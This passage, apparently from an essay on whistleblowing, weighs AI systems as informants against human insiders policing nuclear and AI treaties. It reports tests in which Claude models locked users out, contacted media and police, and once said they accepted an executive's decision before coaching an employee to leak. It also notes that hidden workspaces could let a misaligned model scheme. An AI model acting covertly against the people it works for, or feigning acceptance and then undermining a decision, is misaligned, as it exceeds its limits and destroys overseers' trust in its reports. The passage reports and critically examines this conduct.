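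The models also differed. Without the instruction to report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at least mentioned a harmful plain-text message in 29 of 32 sessions, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. When the researchers added the instruction and disguised the messages with a letter-substitution code, GPT-5.6 Sol reported all 64. OpenAI was running the same model in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An instruction to report might therefore have produced a warning, though an office task is much easier than resisting hundreds of other agents. In 11 plain-text sessions, Guey and colleagues confirmed that a model had interpreted the message and still not told the user.

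Telling the user is also much less drastic than reporting the user to someone else. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported users in tests. According to the passage quoted in Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, the model would lock users out of systems or email the media and police when it found egregious wrongdoing, had access to a command line and had been told to "take initiative". In one test it found apparent fraud in a fictional drug company's safety data. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* explains that the news caused a backlash among developers, although Anthropic had not designed the behaviour. The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to compare models. According to the instructions reproduced by Willison, it counts attempts to contact government agencies or the media, but not internal emails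 or warnings to the user.

In a later test, researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional Anthropic safety team, with instructions that included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Claude found conflicting results in a safety test of a model the company was about to release. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reports that Claude took the matter to a simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Claude told him it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and coached her on leaking it.

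Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. That is a good reason not to treat the test as a forecast of what Claude would do in a real office. The test does show that the model could act this way, including after promising to accept a decision.

### The case against AI informants

AI systems have no career or family to lose, and they can read far more records than any employee. The first difficulty with relying on them to report misconduct is that they can be wrong. Dubach, in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, quotes Anthropic's warning that such reporting could misfire if a model has incomplete or misleading information. At the scale of a lab, even a small error rate would produce many false reports. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, ten of which involve real misconduct. If they report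 nine of the ten, but also one innocent task in every thousand, reviewers will receive about 1,000 false reports along with the nine real ones. Each false report could accuse an innocent person, and someone who wanted to harm a colleague could plant evidence for an agent to find.

Another difficulty is that an AI informant may have to hide its suspicions from the user it is investigating. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes private workspaces that reviewers and monitors can read but the user can't, and concedes that a misaligned model could use them to scheme. Training a model to deceive some users for good reasons might also make it more willing to deceive others. A more cautious rule would let a model refuse to help with wrongdoing but forbid it to act secretly against the person it works for.

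Aengus Lynch, who led the research on the fictional leak, asked who was accountable for it, since nobody had told Claude to leak anything and the employee had learned much of what she knew from Claude. An investigator can question a human source about motives and hold that person responsible for a false accusation, but can't really do either with a model.

Anthropic treats the behaviour as unintended. The essay quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, which recommends against giving such models powerful tools in settings where they might encounter apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. A lab's own research systems could easily be such a setting.

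These objections are strongest against models that contact the press or police on their own initiative, and much weaker against a model that follows a written instruction to report specific events to named reviewers, who can check the evidence before accusing anyone. A dated report would also prove later that the company knew. But the company writes the instruction, trains the model and chooses the reviewers, so AI informants are least dependable when the company's leaders are hiding something. The company can't control an employee's willingness to speak in the same way.

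### Insiders as a check on treaties

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, argued in the early 1990s that inspectors and satellites would not be enough to police a ban on nuclear weapons. He proposed adding "societal verification", in which countries that joined the ban would pass laws giving their citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. A government planning to cheat would then have to worry that any scientist or technician it needed might report it.

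Mordechai Vanunu is the best-known example of what one technician can reveal. While working at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, where he was employed from 1976 to 1985, he secretly photographed the site, and he later took the pictures to the *Sunday Times* in London. In October 1986 the newspaper reported that Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Foreign governments had long believed that Israel had the bomb, but American scientists who visited Dimona in the 1960s had not found the underground plutonium separation plant that Vanunu described. He did not expose a breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Israel had not joined it.

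Days before the article appeared, an Israeli agent persuaded Vanunu to fly to Rome, where other agents seized him and took him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. His case is evidence that an insider can find what visiting inspectors miss, and that a state can give other insiders strong reason to hesitate before doing the same.

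A country that secretly continued a project banned under an international AI agreement could gain on rivals that had stopped. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, argue that an international whistleblower programme could make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of discovery. They recommend rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, enough staff to sort the tips, and advice for people who are unsure whether to come forward. They also suggest American visas for foreign informants.

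In a random sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers, at least 87 per cent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least two-thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent, and four of the 30 received death threats. But the sample includes only whistleblowers who succeeded, and 73 per cent of the cases took place in the United States. It therefore can't show how often people stay silent, and it provides little evidence about secret projects in countries that imprison people for speaking.

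The disclosure model doesn't fill this gap. For a secret AI project with 500 people who know its purpose, the chance of disclosure within five years is about 1 per cent with Grimes's lowest *p*, 46 per cent with his highest and 92 per cent with the invented 0.1 per cent. A range that wide is of little use to a government deciding whether to trust a treaty. The government could reasonably use informants to supplement other checks, such as monitoring computer chips and electricity use, but not to replace them.

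Insiders would also be more likely to expose cheating by some parties than by others. Suppose two countries each hide a project of 500 people for five years. In the first, *p*, the chance that any one person exposes the project in a given year, is 0.1 per cent. In the second, where the police watch researchers and could punish their families, it is 0.01 per cent. The probability that an insider exposes the cheating would be 92 per cent in the first country and 22 per cent in the second. The more repressive government would therefore find it safer to cheat, and the other would know this when it signed.

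Visas and rewards reduce this difference only if people can leave the country to use them. Pasechnik could defect because Biopreparat had let him travel to France. A government hiding an AI project could bar its researchers from travelling abroad.
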